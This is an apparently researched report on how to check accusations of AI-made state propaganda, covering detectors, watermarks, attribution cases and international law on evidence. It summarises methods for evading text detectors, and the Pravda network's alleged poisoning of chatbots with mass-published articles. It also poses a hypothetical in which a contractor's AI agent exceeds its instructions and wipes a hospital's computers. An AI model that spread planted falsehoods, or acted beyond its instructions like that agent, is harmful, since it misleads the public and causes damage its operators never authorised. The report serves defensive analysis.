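LAMEHUG's prompts were in its code, where other researchers could read them. But propaganda usually reaches the public as a finished post, picture or video, with no record of how it was made. AI developers can sometimes match their logs to a published post. Everyone else has to look for signs of AI in the content, mistakes its makers left behind, or links between the accounts and websites that spread it.

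### Text detectors

A text detector scores how likely a passage is to be machine-written and flags anything above a chosen threshold. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are, because language models tend to produce likely ones. Others learn from labeled examples of human and AI writing.

The best commercial AI-text detectors do well on long, polished texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports a test of two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, on admissions essays submitted before ChatGPT came out, so nearly any flag was a false alarm. Both detectors flagged very few essays. But GPTZero's false alarm rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted its less certain flags and essays it labeled "mixed".

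Social media posts are much shorter, and some detectors fail on them. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set each detector to a 1% false alarm rate and then shortened the texts to 50 words. Fast-DetectGPT caught only 32% of the machine-written texts, down from 72%. RADAR caught 74%, up from 24%, but it also wrongly flagged 61% of the human texts. A third detector, Binoculars, stayed stable.

*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) cites a comparison of 13 detectors whose false alarm rates on human writing ranged from 0% to 100%. An official who says "a detector" found AI content, without naming the detector, therefore tells the public very little. Detectors are also known to mistake text by people writing in a second language for AI output, so an immigrant commenting on an election could look like a foreign bot.

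Propagandists can also evade detectors, so a post that passes one may still be machine-written. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, generated 505,159 posts on 11 controversial topics. Detectors could spot the posts under the usual research conditions, in which the detectors have access to the models that wrote them. Detection dropped dramatically when the researchers used models they had trained further and kept private, as a capable propagandist would. Paraphrasing also makes text harder to detect. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), three leading detectors caught only 52% to 71% of DeepSeek's text after a tool had rewritten it to sound more human.

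### Why most flagged posts may be human

Even a good detector can mislead if few of the posts it checks are machine-written. Suppose Norland's election agency checks 10,000 posts about an election with a detector that catches 90% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones.

| | If 5% of posts are machine-written | If 0.5% are |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written posts | 500 | 50 |
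| Machine-written posts flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Human posts | 9,500 | 9,950 |
| Human posts flagged | 190 | 199 |
| Share of flagged posts that are machine-written | 70% | 18% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but in the second, a minister who called all 244 flagged posts "AI propaganda" would be wrong about 199 of them.

The agency can correct its estimate of the total if it knows the error rates. It subtracts the false alarm rate from the share of posts flagged, then divides by the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. In the first column, the detector flags 6.4% of posts, and (6.4 − 2) / (90 − 2) gives the right answer of 5%.

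But when AI posts are rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can make this correction unreliable. In the second column, the detector flags 2.44% of posts. If the real false alarm rate were 2.44% instead of 2%, people could have written all 10,000 posts. Errors of that size are realistic. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found false alarm rates on ordinary web pages above the 1% that its researchers had set using benchmark texts.

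Testing many posts from one account gives stronger evidence than testing one. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of human-written posts, a person who writes 20 posts should trigger 0.4 false alarms on average, so 15 flagged posts would be very hard to explain by chance. The detector could still be flagging them all for the same wrong reason, such as the writer's imperfect English. To check for this, the agency would need to run the same detector on posts by real people who write in a similar way.

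### Images, video and voices

Researchers often grade image detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image. Random guessing scores 50%. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, used more than 500,000 deepfake images and found that fewer than half of the detectors they tested scored above 60%. JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploaded pictures, made some detectors significantly worse.

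*FakeI2V-Bench* (2026) reports that ten of 12 image detectors did worse on frames from AI-generated videos than on still images. The best reached 71.78% on the video frames. Commercial products may do better, but none reached 90% accuracy on a collection of deepfakes from social media in 2024, cited in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). *AUDDT* (2025) found that a voice detector's accuracy fell to near chance on speech recorded outside a studio.

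Chatbots are even less reliable at identifying AI-generated videos. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, showed videos made with OpenAI's Sora to three leading chatbots, including OpenAI's own ChatGPT. They failed to recognize the videos as AI-generated in 78% to 95% of its tests.

Fact-checkers can often show that a video is false without knowing how someone made it. In October 2024, a video spread in which a man calling himself Matthew Metro accused Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, of abusing him when he was a student. The Washington Post found the real Matthew Metro, who said he wasn't the man in the video. That showed that the video was false, whether its makers had used AI or hired an actor.

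### Watermarks and provenance records

Some AI companies build a watermark into what their models produce. Google's SynthID, for example, marks images with a pattern that software can detect but people can't see. A provenance record is a signed note attached to a file, listing the camera or program that created the file and any later edits. The main standard for these records is Content Credentials.

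A watermark is better evidence than a detector's estimate, because an ordinary photograph is very unlikely to contain one by chance. But someone could add a watermark to a real photograph by making a small edit with an AI tool, then cite it to dismiss the photograph as fake. A missing watermark proves little, since people who run open-weight models can leave it out, and a missing provenance record proves even less, because taking a screenshot removes it. Neither a watermark nor a provenance record identifies the person who made the content.

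When AI-generated content contains a watermark, the public often isn't told. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) examined AI-generated content that French political parties posted during the March 2026 municipal elections. Most of it had no visible label, even when it contained a watermark such as SynthID.

### Leftover prompts and shared servers

Operators sometimes publish their AI prompts by accident. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes a post on a Chinese content farm, a site that mass-produces articles. The post contained a line from a prompt asking for a rewrite in Traditional Chinese for Taiwanese readers, in no more than 500 words. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but a team led by the political scientist Austin Wang found it in the post's editing history.

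The prompt revealed the intended audience as well as the use of AI. It didn't reveal who was paying for the article.

Shared servers can link one fake website to others. In June 2024, someone registered ensemble-24.fr, which imitated the site of French President Emmanuel Macron's coalition and offered voters 100 euros for their support. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, found that the site used the same two internet addresses as a fake Berlin newspaper. Those addresses were also close to ones used by CopyCop, a pro-Russian network of fake news sites. Microsoft and Recorded Future reached the same conclusion, according to the full French report published by SGDSN, VIGINUM's parent office. Researchers can repeat this kind of check without secret information by looking up old addresses in commercial databases.

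### The Meliorator bots

In July 2024, American authorities took action against a network of fake accounts on X that ran on software called Meliorator. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* announced that authorities had seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts, which often posed as Americans. The FBI said a senior editor at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had overseen the software's development.

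A specific allegation supports the claim that these accounts formed a network. According to CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm*, the warrants allege that the operators used the two domains to register all 968 accounts, which hundreds of unconnected Americans wouldn't have done. X could check this against its registration records, but outsiders couldn't. SiliconANGLE's *Justice Department seizes domains linked to Russian disinformation campaign* (2024) reported that X then suspended the accounts voluntarily. This suggests that X found the allegation credible, but it may have relied on the FBI's list.

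The Justice Department claimed only that the operators had used "elements" of AI to create fictitious profiles. A simple program that combines random names, towns and hobbies could do much of that, and a small team could write 968 profiles by hand. The number of accounts therefore isn't evidence that the operators needed AI, though AI may have saved them some time.

### The Moscow center and Storm-1516

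When the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in December 2024, it made a more detailed claim about AI. It said the center had built its own server to run generative AI tools, so that foreign hosting companies couldn't block it. The GRU had helped pay for the server and the apartment that housed it, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The Treasury also cited about 100 fake news websites and a manipulated video of a vice-presidential candidate. It didn't name the candidate, as GZERO Media's *Questions remain after sanctions on a Russian disinformation network* pointed out, but the description fits the Walz video.

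Without an AI company's logs, the best evidence for this claim would be the machine itself or the payment records, and the Treasury released neither.

But outsiders had already confirmed part of the story. In May 2024, seven months before the sanctions, Recorded Future reported that CopyCop was using language models to rewrite news articles and had left some of the prompts in the text. John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia, ran the network. In October, The Washington Post described documents from a European intelligence service that connected Dougan to Korovin, the center's director, and to a GRU officer. The Treasury may have used the same documents, so the Post's report and the sanctions may not be independent evidence about the GRU, though this doesn't affect Recorded Future's finding about AI.

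France's VIGINUM published the most detailed official account in May 2025. It analyzed 77 campaigns run between August 2023 and March 2025 by Storm-1516, Microsoft's name for an operation that overlaps heavily with CopyCop, and listed all of them with many archived links. Thirty-five attacked Ukraine, and 14 falsely accused President Volodymyr Zelensky or people close to him of spending stolen aid on luxuries such as yachts and a casino.

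Fact-checkers could test these stories one by one, and often already had. EDMO's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* notes that the Italian fact-checking site Facta had repeatedly exposed the network's fakes before the French report came out. In one case, a supposed journalist claimed that Zelensky's mother-in-law had bought a villa in Egypt. A later story said Ukrainian agents had murdered him for making the claim, which Egypt's interior ministry denied.

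VIGINUM's report was careful about AI and about who was responsible. It describes deepfakes, but also edited images and videos with amateur actors, so "77 AI campaigns" would be wrong. Its chapter titles call Dougan's involvement proven, describe the Prigozhin and Dugin circles only as close to the operation, and say that a Russian intelligence service "potentially" coordinated it. (Yevgeny Prigozhin founded Russia's best-known troll farm, the Internet Research Agency.)

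The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) was less careful than VIGINUM's technical report, published the same day. It said Russia had "created" the group as part of its information war. That may be true, but VIGINUM, which did the investigation, did not go that far. The technical report is the better source for what France can support.

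Other investigators agree more on Russia's responsibility than on which Russian organization was involved. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, lists several attributions. Microsoft considers Storm-1516 a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, while the Treasury pointed to Korovin's center. VIGINUM thought the center might produce the content, partly because the Treasury had sanctioned the center, so on that point the French report is not fully independent support for the American accusation. The attributions don't necessarily conflict, because these organizations may have worked together.

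Storm-1516 was also behind one of four cases of foreign interference in France's March 2026 municipal elections, VIGINUM's deputy head told IRIS (2026), a French think tank. A second known pro-Russian operation was behind another. Foreign AI content doesn't always come from a state. French authorities traced a network of fake sites about the Paris mayoral race to people in South Asia who mainly wanted to make money, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Disinformation Targets Paris Municipal Election Candidates* (2026).

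### China and the Rafale

In May 2025, Pakistan used Chinese-made J-10 fighters against India, which flew French Rafales. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, accused China of a campaign to hurt Rafale sales. In a passage that ThePrint quotes, the commission cited French intelligence and said China had used fake accounts to spread "AI and video game images" of supposed wreckage.

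The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission later corrected its report. Its *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025) removes the references to AI images and fake accounts. The commission no longer says China started the campaign, but that it "actively participated" by spreading mislabeled photographs and video game clips. The commission also acknowledged errors about what French intelligence had said and which Chinese jet the campaign promoted.

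The commission seems to have made this mistake by combining an online campaign with a separate French intelligence assessment, judging from an Associated Press story from July 2025. French officials described AI-generated content, and researchers counted more than 1,000 new accounts that praised Chinese technology. But French military officials said they couldn't link the online campaign directly to the Chinese government, according to the copy in The Independent. The intelligence assessment was about Chinese officials who had lobbied foreign governments against buying Rafales.

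The correction means that the commission no longer accuses China of spreading AI images of Rafale wreckage, though someone may still have made them. The remaining claim is easier to check because the commission now cites public posts, including one by the state-owned newspaper China Daily about crashed Indian jets. China dismissed the original accusation and said the commission had "no credibility at all", according to Arab News' *China ran campaign to discredit French Rafale fighter after India-Pakistan conflict* (2025). China was right to object to the wording about AI, but its general attack on the commission's credibility didn't help anyone find the error.

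### Taiwan's 2026 elections

Taiwan's main intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, told lawmakers in October 2026 that China had expanded its use of AI to influence the November local elections. Lee (2026), in *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections*, reports that the agency counted more than 2.5 million disputed or false items from China in the first nine months of the year, up about 48%.

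That number covers disputed items as well as false ones, and it isn't a count of AI-generated posts. Better monitoring could explain part of the increase.

Taiwan's police were more cautious about where election disinformation came from. In November, a senior officer said it was hard to tell whether the source was China, because the people responsible hid their locations with VPNs. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) reports that the police had handled 251 cases by November 16, of which 145 involved Taiwanese suspects. Both agencies may be right, because the intelligence agency counted many kinds of content and may have evidence that the police don't. Some of the Taiwanese suspects could also have worked for China.

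Independent evidence supports part of the intelligence agency's claim. The leftover prompt that Wang's team found shows that at least one Chinese content farm used AI to write for Taiwanese readers. In March 2026, Meta described a network from China that posed as Taiwanese and criticized Taiwan's ruling party on Facebook, though Jao thinks the network relied on manual coordination. NewsGuard found another 294 fake accounts on Threads, set up as dating profiles, that seemed ready to influence Taiwanese voters. China is therefore very likely targeting Taiwan, and some of the operators use AI, but outsiders can't confirm how many of the 2.5 million items AI produced.

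### The Pravda network and chatbots

Other claims concern the use of AI to spread propaganda. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in many languages. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported for NewsGuard that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. They said its purpose was to influence chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". In their test, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

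For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran their own test that April. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in three prompt styles | 13 prompts, each entered 32 times |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | About 33% | 5% |
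| Published the full set of prompts | No | Yes |

Much of the gap probably comes from the prompts. NewsGuard's three styles are a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from someone who wants to spread it. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 10% of its answers to each of the first two styles, but 80% of the time when someone asks it to write the false story. Its overall score would be 33%, though a person who asked an honest question would get the false claim only 10% of the time. (These figures are invented, because NewsGuard's summary doesn't separate the styles.)

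Alyukov and colleagues mostly asked about the claims directly. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists questions such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" They also used a different set of claims, with five prompts from NewsGuard's report, three about well-known falsehoods and five about obscure stories from Pravda sites.

They also criticized NewsGuard for counting answers that repeated a claim but warned that it was disinformation, though this probably explains less of the gap. In a similar 2024 NewsGuard audit, summarized in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*, 152 of 570 answers stated the falsehood outright and 29 repeated it with a caution. Counting only the outright falsehoods would have lowered the score from 32% to 27%.

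The academic test has weaknesses too. Its 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, so a single prompt that led every chatbot to support a false claim every time would have added almost eight percentage points to the overall rate. The researchers tested only in English and on one day, and they call their study preliminary. The choice of chatbots also matters, since almost all the Pravda citations came from Microsoft's Copilot, and Google's Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers.

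The more important disagreement is about why chatbots cite Pravda sites. All 34 citations came in answers to narrow questions about topics that reliable outlets had barely covered, and none in answers about well-known falsehoods. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they found little else, which is called a "data void". The researchers would expect the network's sites to appear in answers to all kinds of questions if it had successfully groomed the chatbots.

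This is good evidence against broad success, but not against an attempt. Someone who wanted to influence chatbots might publish millions of articles so that a few would fill such gaps. Lawfare argues that both explanations play a part. To separate them, researchers could compare obscure falsehoods that Pravda published with equally obscure ones that it didn't. If the chatbots repeated the two kinds equally often, the network's articles would have made little difference.

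NewsGuard found that chatbots failed a third of the time on 15 claims it had chosen because they were false, using prompts that included some meant to make the chatbots fail. A politician who says that "a third of what chatbots say about Russia is propaganda" misstates this result. Neither test measured how often ordinary users see such claims. Both tests are more than a year old, and the companies have since replaced the models.

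### Did anyone see it, and did it change their minds?

The reach of propaganda varies widely. Google found that a Chinese campaign with AI-generated news anchors got practically no engagement from real users during Taiwan's 2024 election. Some Storm-1516 stories have had millions of views, and Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance repeated one of them.

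Counts of content don't measure reach either, since a thousand videos with 50 views each would reach fewer people than one video that a vice president shared. Microsoft recorded more than 1,000 AI-generated Storm-1516 videos in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*. The European Union's diplomatic service found AI content in 27% of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia scales up disinformation operations with AI, new report shows*. The service left 65% of the incidents unattributed.

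The best evidence that AI made a difference is about how much operators could publish. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site linked to Dougan, before and after it began using OpenAI's models. Afterwards, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, these articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. AI therefore seems to have helped the operators publish more without making the articles less persuasive, but people may react differently to an article in an experiment than when they scroll past it.

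Showing that propaganda changed people's views outside an experiment is harder still. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Americans whose Twitter feeds had included posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016. They found no meaningful link between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting. The result shows that even a large, well-documented operation may persuade very few people, but it doesn't rule out an effect from today's AI propaganda, because the 2016 campaign didn't use language models.

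Operators' claims about their own success are unreliable. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to confuse researchers and justify their budgets. RUSI's *Russia, AI and the Future of Disinformation Warfare* found Russian groups boasting about how effective AI is. Dougan told Russian officials in Moscow that by spreading Russian narratives, "we can actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi and Blachez said their audit validated that promise. But Dougan had an obvious reason to impress the officials, so his statement is weak evidence that he succeeded, though decent evidence of what he wanted to do.

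### Two ways to grade an accusation

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, or DFRLab, developed a scoring scheme for its tracker of foreign interference allegations in the 2020 US election. An accusation gets one point for each of 18 statements that is true of it:

- Five concern the credibility of the accuser, such as whether it has a financial interest in the result.
- Three concern objectivity, such as whether the headline matches the content.
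- Five concern evidence, such as whether the accuser explains the methods used.
- Five concern transparency, such as whether outsiders can repeat the analysis.

VIGINUM's report on Storm-1516 would do well on transparency, because it lists its cases, links to archived copies and gives a confidence level for important findings. The commission's original Rafale claim would do badly, because readers could not repeat the analysis and the French officials it relied on had not made the link to Beijing.

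The scheme makes accusations easy to compare, but it weights every statement equally, so an accurate headline earns as much as independent corroboration. The total also measures how well the accuser presented its case rather than how likely the accusation is to be right. The FBI's one-page statement about the Sony hack would have earned few points for transparency, yet its conclusion held up.

James Pamment and Victoria Smith proposed a different method in *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (2022), published by two research centers that work with NATO and the European Union. They sort evidence into technical, behavioral and contextual types, and ask whether each piece comes from open, private or classified sources. They add a legal and ethical assessment, which covers questions such as whether publishing an accusation could harm someone. Applied to Storm-1516, the first part might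 look like this:

| Type of evidence | What the public can see | Who may have more |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Fake sites that share internet addresses | Hosting companies and domain registrars |
| Behavioral | Throwaway accounts post a story, then paid outlets and pro-Russian accounts repeat it | Social media companies |
| Contextual | Stories that attack Ukraine and its supporters | Intelligence agencies, if they have records of orders or payments |

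This method produces no score, so two analysts could fill in the same table and still disagree about Russia's role. But it shows them which evidence is missing and whom to ask for it. It also makes it harder to rely on the contextual evidence alone, which would fit an enthusiastic supporter of Russia just as well as a GRU officer.

Both schemes were designed mainly to judge who was responsible, so an accusation could score well on either with almost no evidence that anyone used AI. Anyone applying them to alleged AI propaganda should separately grade the claim that AI was used, based on whether the evidence is a leftover prompt, a watermark, a company's logs or only a detector's score.

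## Does international law require accusers to show evidence?

A government that accuses a rival without publishing evidence usually breaks no law, though it may fail to persuade anyone. Whether the accuser must publish evidence is easily confused with two other legal questions: what makes a state responsible for hackers' acts, and how strong the proof must be. The rules on responsibility are fairly settled, but those on proof are vague. Many Western governments say they have no legal duty to publish evidence.

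### When a state is responsible

The basic rules come from articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) applies them to hacking. Two Chinese and two European lawyers wrote the paper, and they say where they disagree.

A state is responsible for what its own agencies do. If an officer of Russia's GRU or America's NSA uses official equipment to shut down a foreign power grid, the state is responsible even if the officer disobeyed orders, but not if the officer was hacking purely for private profit.

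A state is responsible for what private hackers do if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. The usual test of control comes from a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court didn't hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, because the evidence didn't show that it controlled the operations in which the abuses took place. Likewise, paying hackers, sheltering them or giving them tools is not enough to make a state responsible for what they do.

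The US Treasury said that the GRU helped pay for the Moscow center's AI server. Under this test, that alone would not make Russia legally responsible for the center's fake stories. The Treasury also said that a GRU officer directed the center's head, which might make Russia responsible if the officer directed the stories themselves. The unnamed officials who linked the CIA breach to China didn't say which of these relationships they meant, if any.

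Some lawyers prefer a looser test, under which a state is responsible for a group if it supports the group and helps plan its activities. This test would cover more hackers who work for governments. But an international tribunal devised it for organized armed groups, and many hacking groups are too loosely organized to fit it.

Using an AI tool doesn't change the rule, which concerns the link between the state and the people who launched the operation. CCDCOE's *Attribution*, an overview by a NATO-affiliated research center, gives Germany's position that a state must control the operation but doesn't need "detailed insight into or influence over all particulars", especially technical ones. Germany was writing about private hackers, but the reasoning also fits AI agents. A commander who chooses the target and starts the agent controls the operation even without knowing which password the agent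 will try first.

An AI agent's autonomy could matter more if a contractor runs it. Suppose Sudland hires a company to copy Norland's tax records, and the company's AI agent also wipes a hospital's computers without being told to. If Sudland's army had run the agent, Sudland would probably be responsible for both acts. But a state generally isn't responsible when a contractor goes beyond its instructions, so Sudland could argue that this is what happened at the hospital. Norland might need the agent's logs to rebut this.

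A state can also be responsible for an operation that broke no international law. Eichensehr notes that lawyers generally think international law doesn't prohibit traditional espionage. So even proof that Chinese spies had read the CIA's files might not establish a violation. Without a violation, the victim has fewer lawful ways to respond, because a state may take countermeasures (retaliation that would normally be unlawful) only against a state that broke the law first.

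### How strong the proof has to be

The International Law Commission deliberately left evidence out of its articles. Courts and scholars use four main standards, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- Prima facie evidence supports a claim unless the other side rebuts it.
- A preponderance of the evidence makes the claim more likely true than false.
- Clear and convincing evidence makes it much more likely true than false.
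- Proof beyond reasonable doubt leaves no rational doubt.

The ICJ has never chosen a single standard of proof for all cases. In 2003 one of its judges, Rosalyn Higgins, complained that the court hadn't explained what standard it was using. The court was clearer in 2007, when it ruled in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia that charges of exceptional gravity require "fully conclusive" evidence, including evidence of who was responsible. It found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica, but not that Serbia had directed or controlled them.

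Many lawyers infer that graver accusations or harsher responses require stronger proof. By that reasoning, accusing a state of attacking a tax office would take less proof than accusing it of genocide, but the court hasn't said how much less. The United States says only that states must act reasonably under the circumstances.

In the 2007 judgment, the court also said that, as a general rule, it could give no weight to the mere fact that a prosecutor had brought charges. By that reasoning, the American charges against GRU officers over Olympic Destroyer would carry little weight at the ICJ unless the United States produced the evidence behind them.

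An older case is more encouraging for governments with secret or stolen evidence. In 1946 British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and the British navy later swept the area without Albania's permission. The ICJ condemned the sweep in 1949 but still used the evidence it produced. Britain also refused to hand over some naval orders because they were secret, and the court didn't hold the refusal against Britain.

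The ICJ can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction, so most accusers judge their own evidence. A country that takes countermeasures against the wrong state itself violates international law, even if the mistake was reasonable, according to CCDCOE. If it makes a false accusation but doesn't retaliate, it may damage only its reputation.

### When someone challenges EU sanctions

People under EU sanctions can demand more evidence than an accused state usually can, because they can sue in the EU's own courts. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the EU had sanctioned over alleged links to al-Qaeda. The court held that the EU must show that at least one sufficient reason for the sanctions is well founded, and that the sanctioned person doesn't have to prove innocence.

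The EU can show secret evidence to the judges and withhold some of it from the person. If it won't show the judges either, they have to decide without it. The Council of the EU lost a case this way later in 2013. It had sanctioned Fulmen, an Iranian company, for allegedly supplying equipment to a nuclear site, but argued that its evidence was too confidential to produce.

Neither case was about hacking, but the same courts review the EU's cyber sanctions. If a sanctioned hacker sued, the EU would have to support its claims about what that person did, but it might not have to prove that a government ordered it. Germany says that EU cyber sanctions are not in themselves a legal finding that a state was responsible.

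American sanctions are easier to defend because, as Eichensehr explains, the Treasury needs only a "reasonable basis" for its decisions, and judges defer heavily to them.

### Whether the accuser has to publish the proof

In 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that accusations of wrongful acts against states "should be substantiated". The group also said that tracing an attack to a country's territory or equipment may not be enough to blame that country's government. This second point applies to the Harbin case, where Chinese authorities counted attacks from American internet addresses.

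"Should" expresses an expectation, not a legal duty. The experts didn't say who should see the evidence, so an accuser could claim to have met the norm by showing it to allies, or to the accused state in private. One paper in Levite and colleagues' collection recommends private channels like those in a 1972 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous encounters at sea. Such channels could settle some disputes, but the public would learn nothing from them.

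CCDCOE lists 11 countries that say they have no legal duty to publish the evidence behind their accusations: Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Britain says there is "no general legal obligation" to do so. Germany says it has no such duty even when it retaliates, though it also says that accusers should provide information and reasoning. France concedes that publishing evidence makes an accusation look more legitimate.

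These 11 countries are a minority of the world's states, and most others haven't taken a position. EU Cyber Direct's *Charting of national attribution policies* found that most participants in the UN's expert and working groups had said nothing about attribution. But Chen and colleagues found no country that says in its published legal position that the law requires disclosure. The 11 countries are therefore probably right that the law doesn't currently require it.

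### The argument for a new duty

Eichensehr agrees that states have no duty to show evidence for most cyberattack accusations, but argues that they should create one. A government that publicly blames another state would have to publish enough evidence for others to check the accusation, either by repeating the analysis or by combining the published evidence with their own. She compares this standard to a preponderance of the evidence, with the added condition that outsiders can verify it. Her model is Mandiant's 2013 report on the Chinese army, which included technical appendices that other firms could use.

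Her main argument is that a false accusation can distort international law, because much of that law grows out of what states do and accept as law. In her example, a city loses power, and its government falsely blames another state for a cyberattack. The government then claims that states treat power grids as legitimate targets, and attacks one itself. If the government had published no evidence, the accused state would struggle to disprove the story, but her rule would give other governments a reason to disregard it.

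Eichensehr argues that governments can often publish detailed evidence without exposing spies or secret methods, as indictments and company reports have shown, and that they can cite private research instead of their own secrets. Governments that can do neither, in Eichensehr's view, can choose not to make the accusation publicly.

That reply works better for the claim that an attack used AI than for the claim that a state ordered it. Ukraine's investigators published enough about LAMEHUG for outsiders to confirm that it used AI, without exposing any spies. But the best evidence that a state gave the order may be an intercepted message or an informant. Eichensehr accepts that her rule could lead to fewer accusations, and she prefers a few credible ones to many weak ones. Some governments would then escape public blame for attacks that they did order.

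Speed is another problem. A government may want to warn the public or impose sanctions within days, but American prosecutors took almost four years to publish their detailed case against the alleged Sony hacker. Eichensehr's rule applies only when a government names a state, so it would still allow quick warnings that name none, such as the FBI's notice of December 5, 2026 about AI-enabled attacks. Quick sanctions that name a state would be harder, because the accuser would have to publish the evidence at the same time.

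Her rule might also encourage leaks, which are the hardest kind of accusation to check. Unnamed officials could still tell a newspaper that China was probably responsible, and because their government had made no formal accusation, it would not have to show evidence.

A duty to show evidence could become customary international law if enough states followed it and said they were legally bound to. The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands have made this less likely. They often publish some evidence but call this a policy choice, which keeps the practice from counting toward a legal duty.

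### Do Russia and China meet their own demands?

Russia has told the UN that states should not publicly blame another country "without supplying necessary technical evidence". Two years later, Russia's FSB left the technical evidence for its accusation about hacked iPhones to Kaspersky. Kaspersky didn't back the claims about the NSA and Apple, which were the most politically important, so Russia did not meet its own standard for them.

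The Chinese lawyers on Chen's team also want stricter rules than their European colleagues do, though they weren't speaking for China's government. They argue that the accuser should carry the burden of proof even outside court, and that accusing a state without disclosing evidence makes mistakes and unjustified retaliation more likely. They would also bar states from basing public accusations on illegally obtained evidence. The Europeans think a state may rely on such evidence if its accusation is correct, but must answer separately for obtaining it illegally.

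The ban on illegally obtained evidence would help the accused more than the accuser. Proof that a government ordered an attack is often inside that government's own networks, and an accuser may have to break in to get it.

China's accusations vary in how much evidence they disclose. The Harbin police named three Americans without publishing any code, so they fell well short of the disclosure that the Chinese lawyers favor. China disclosed more in September 2022, when its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the company 360 Security accused the NSA of hacking a university in Xi'an. They described 41 hacking tools and compared them with NSA tools a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked years earlier. Outsiders had copies of the leaked tools, so they could examine one side of the comparison. But other hackers had copies too, which weakened the link to the NSA.

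Paulus's comparison showed that Western governments also often fall short of the norm they endorsed in 2015. Russia and China are inconsistent when they demand proof that they don't provide themselves, but that doesn't make the demand unreasonable.

### The UN's new forum

In 2026, the UN opened its first permanent forum on cybersecurity, the Global Mechanism. It could eventually clarify the rules on evidence, but it has spent much of its first year on procedure. Its opening session in March ended without agreement on an agenda or who would help lead its working groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. Delegates adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027 at the first full session, from July 20 to 24.

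The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the European Union describing how it applies a norm that states should consider all relevant information before blaming anyone. Romania said that a week earlier it and its allies had condemned cyberattacks by groups "controlled by the Russian Federation". The legal test also uses the word "control", but Romania didn't say whether it meant the word in that sense, and its short speech contained no evidence.

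A United Nations transcript of the next day's debate shows that Switzerland, speaking for 33 countries, asked the forum to discuss state responsibility using realistic scenarios. These could include a contractor whose AI agent exceeds its instructions. The Pacific island states and their partners warned against moving too quickly toward new binding rules, because many countries don't yet have enough lawyers who know the existing ones. Russia wants binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by the Russian association NAMIB.

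The UN Global Mechanism decides by consensus, so any country can block a new rule. A duty to publish evidence would need the support of Russia and China, which have asked for more proof, and of the United States and Britain, which deny that they are obliged to provide it. According to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026), the forum is likely to work on applying existing norms for now rather than writing new ones.

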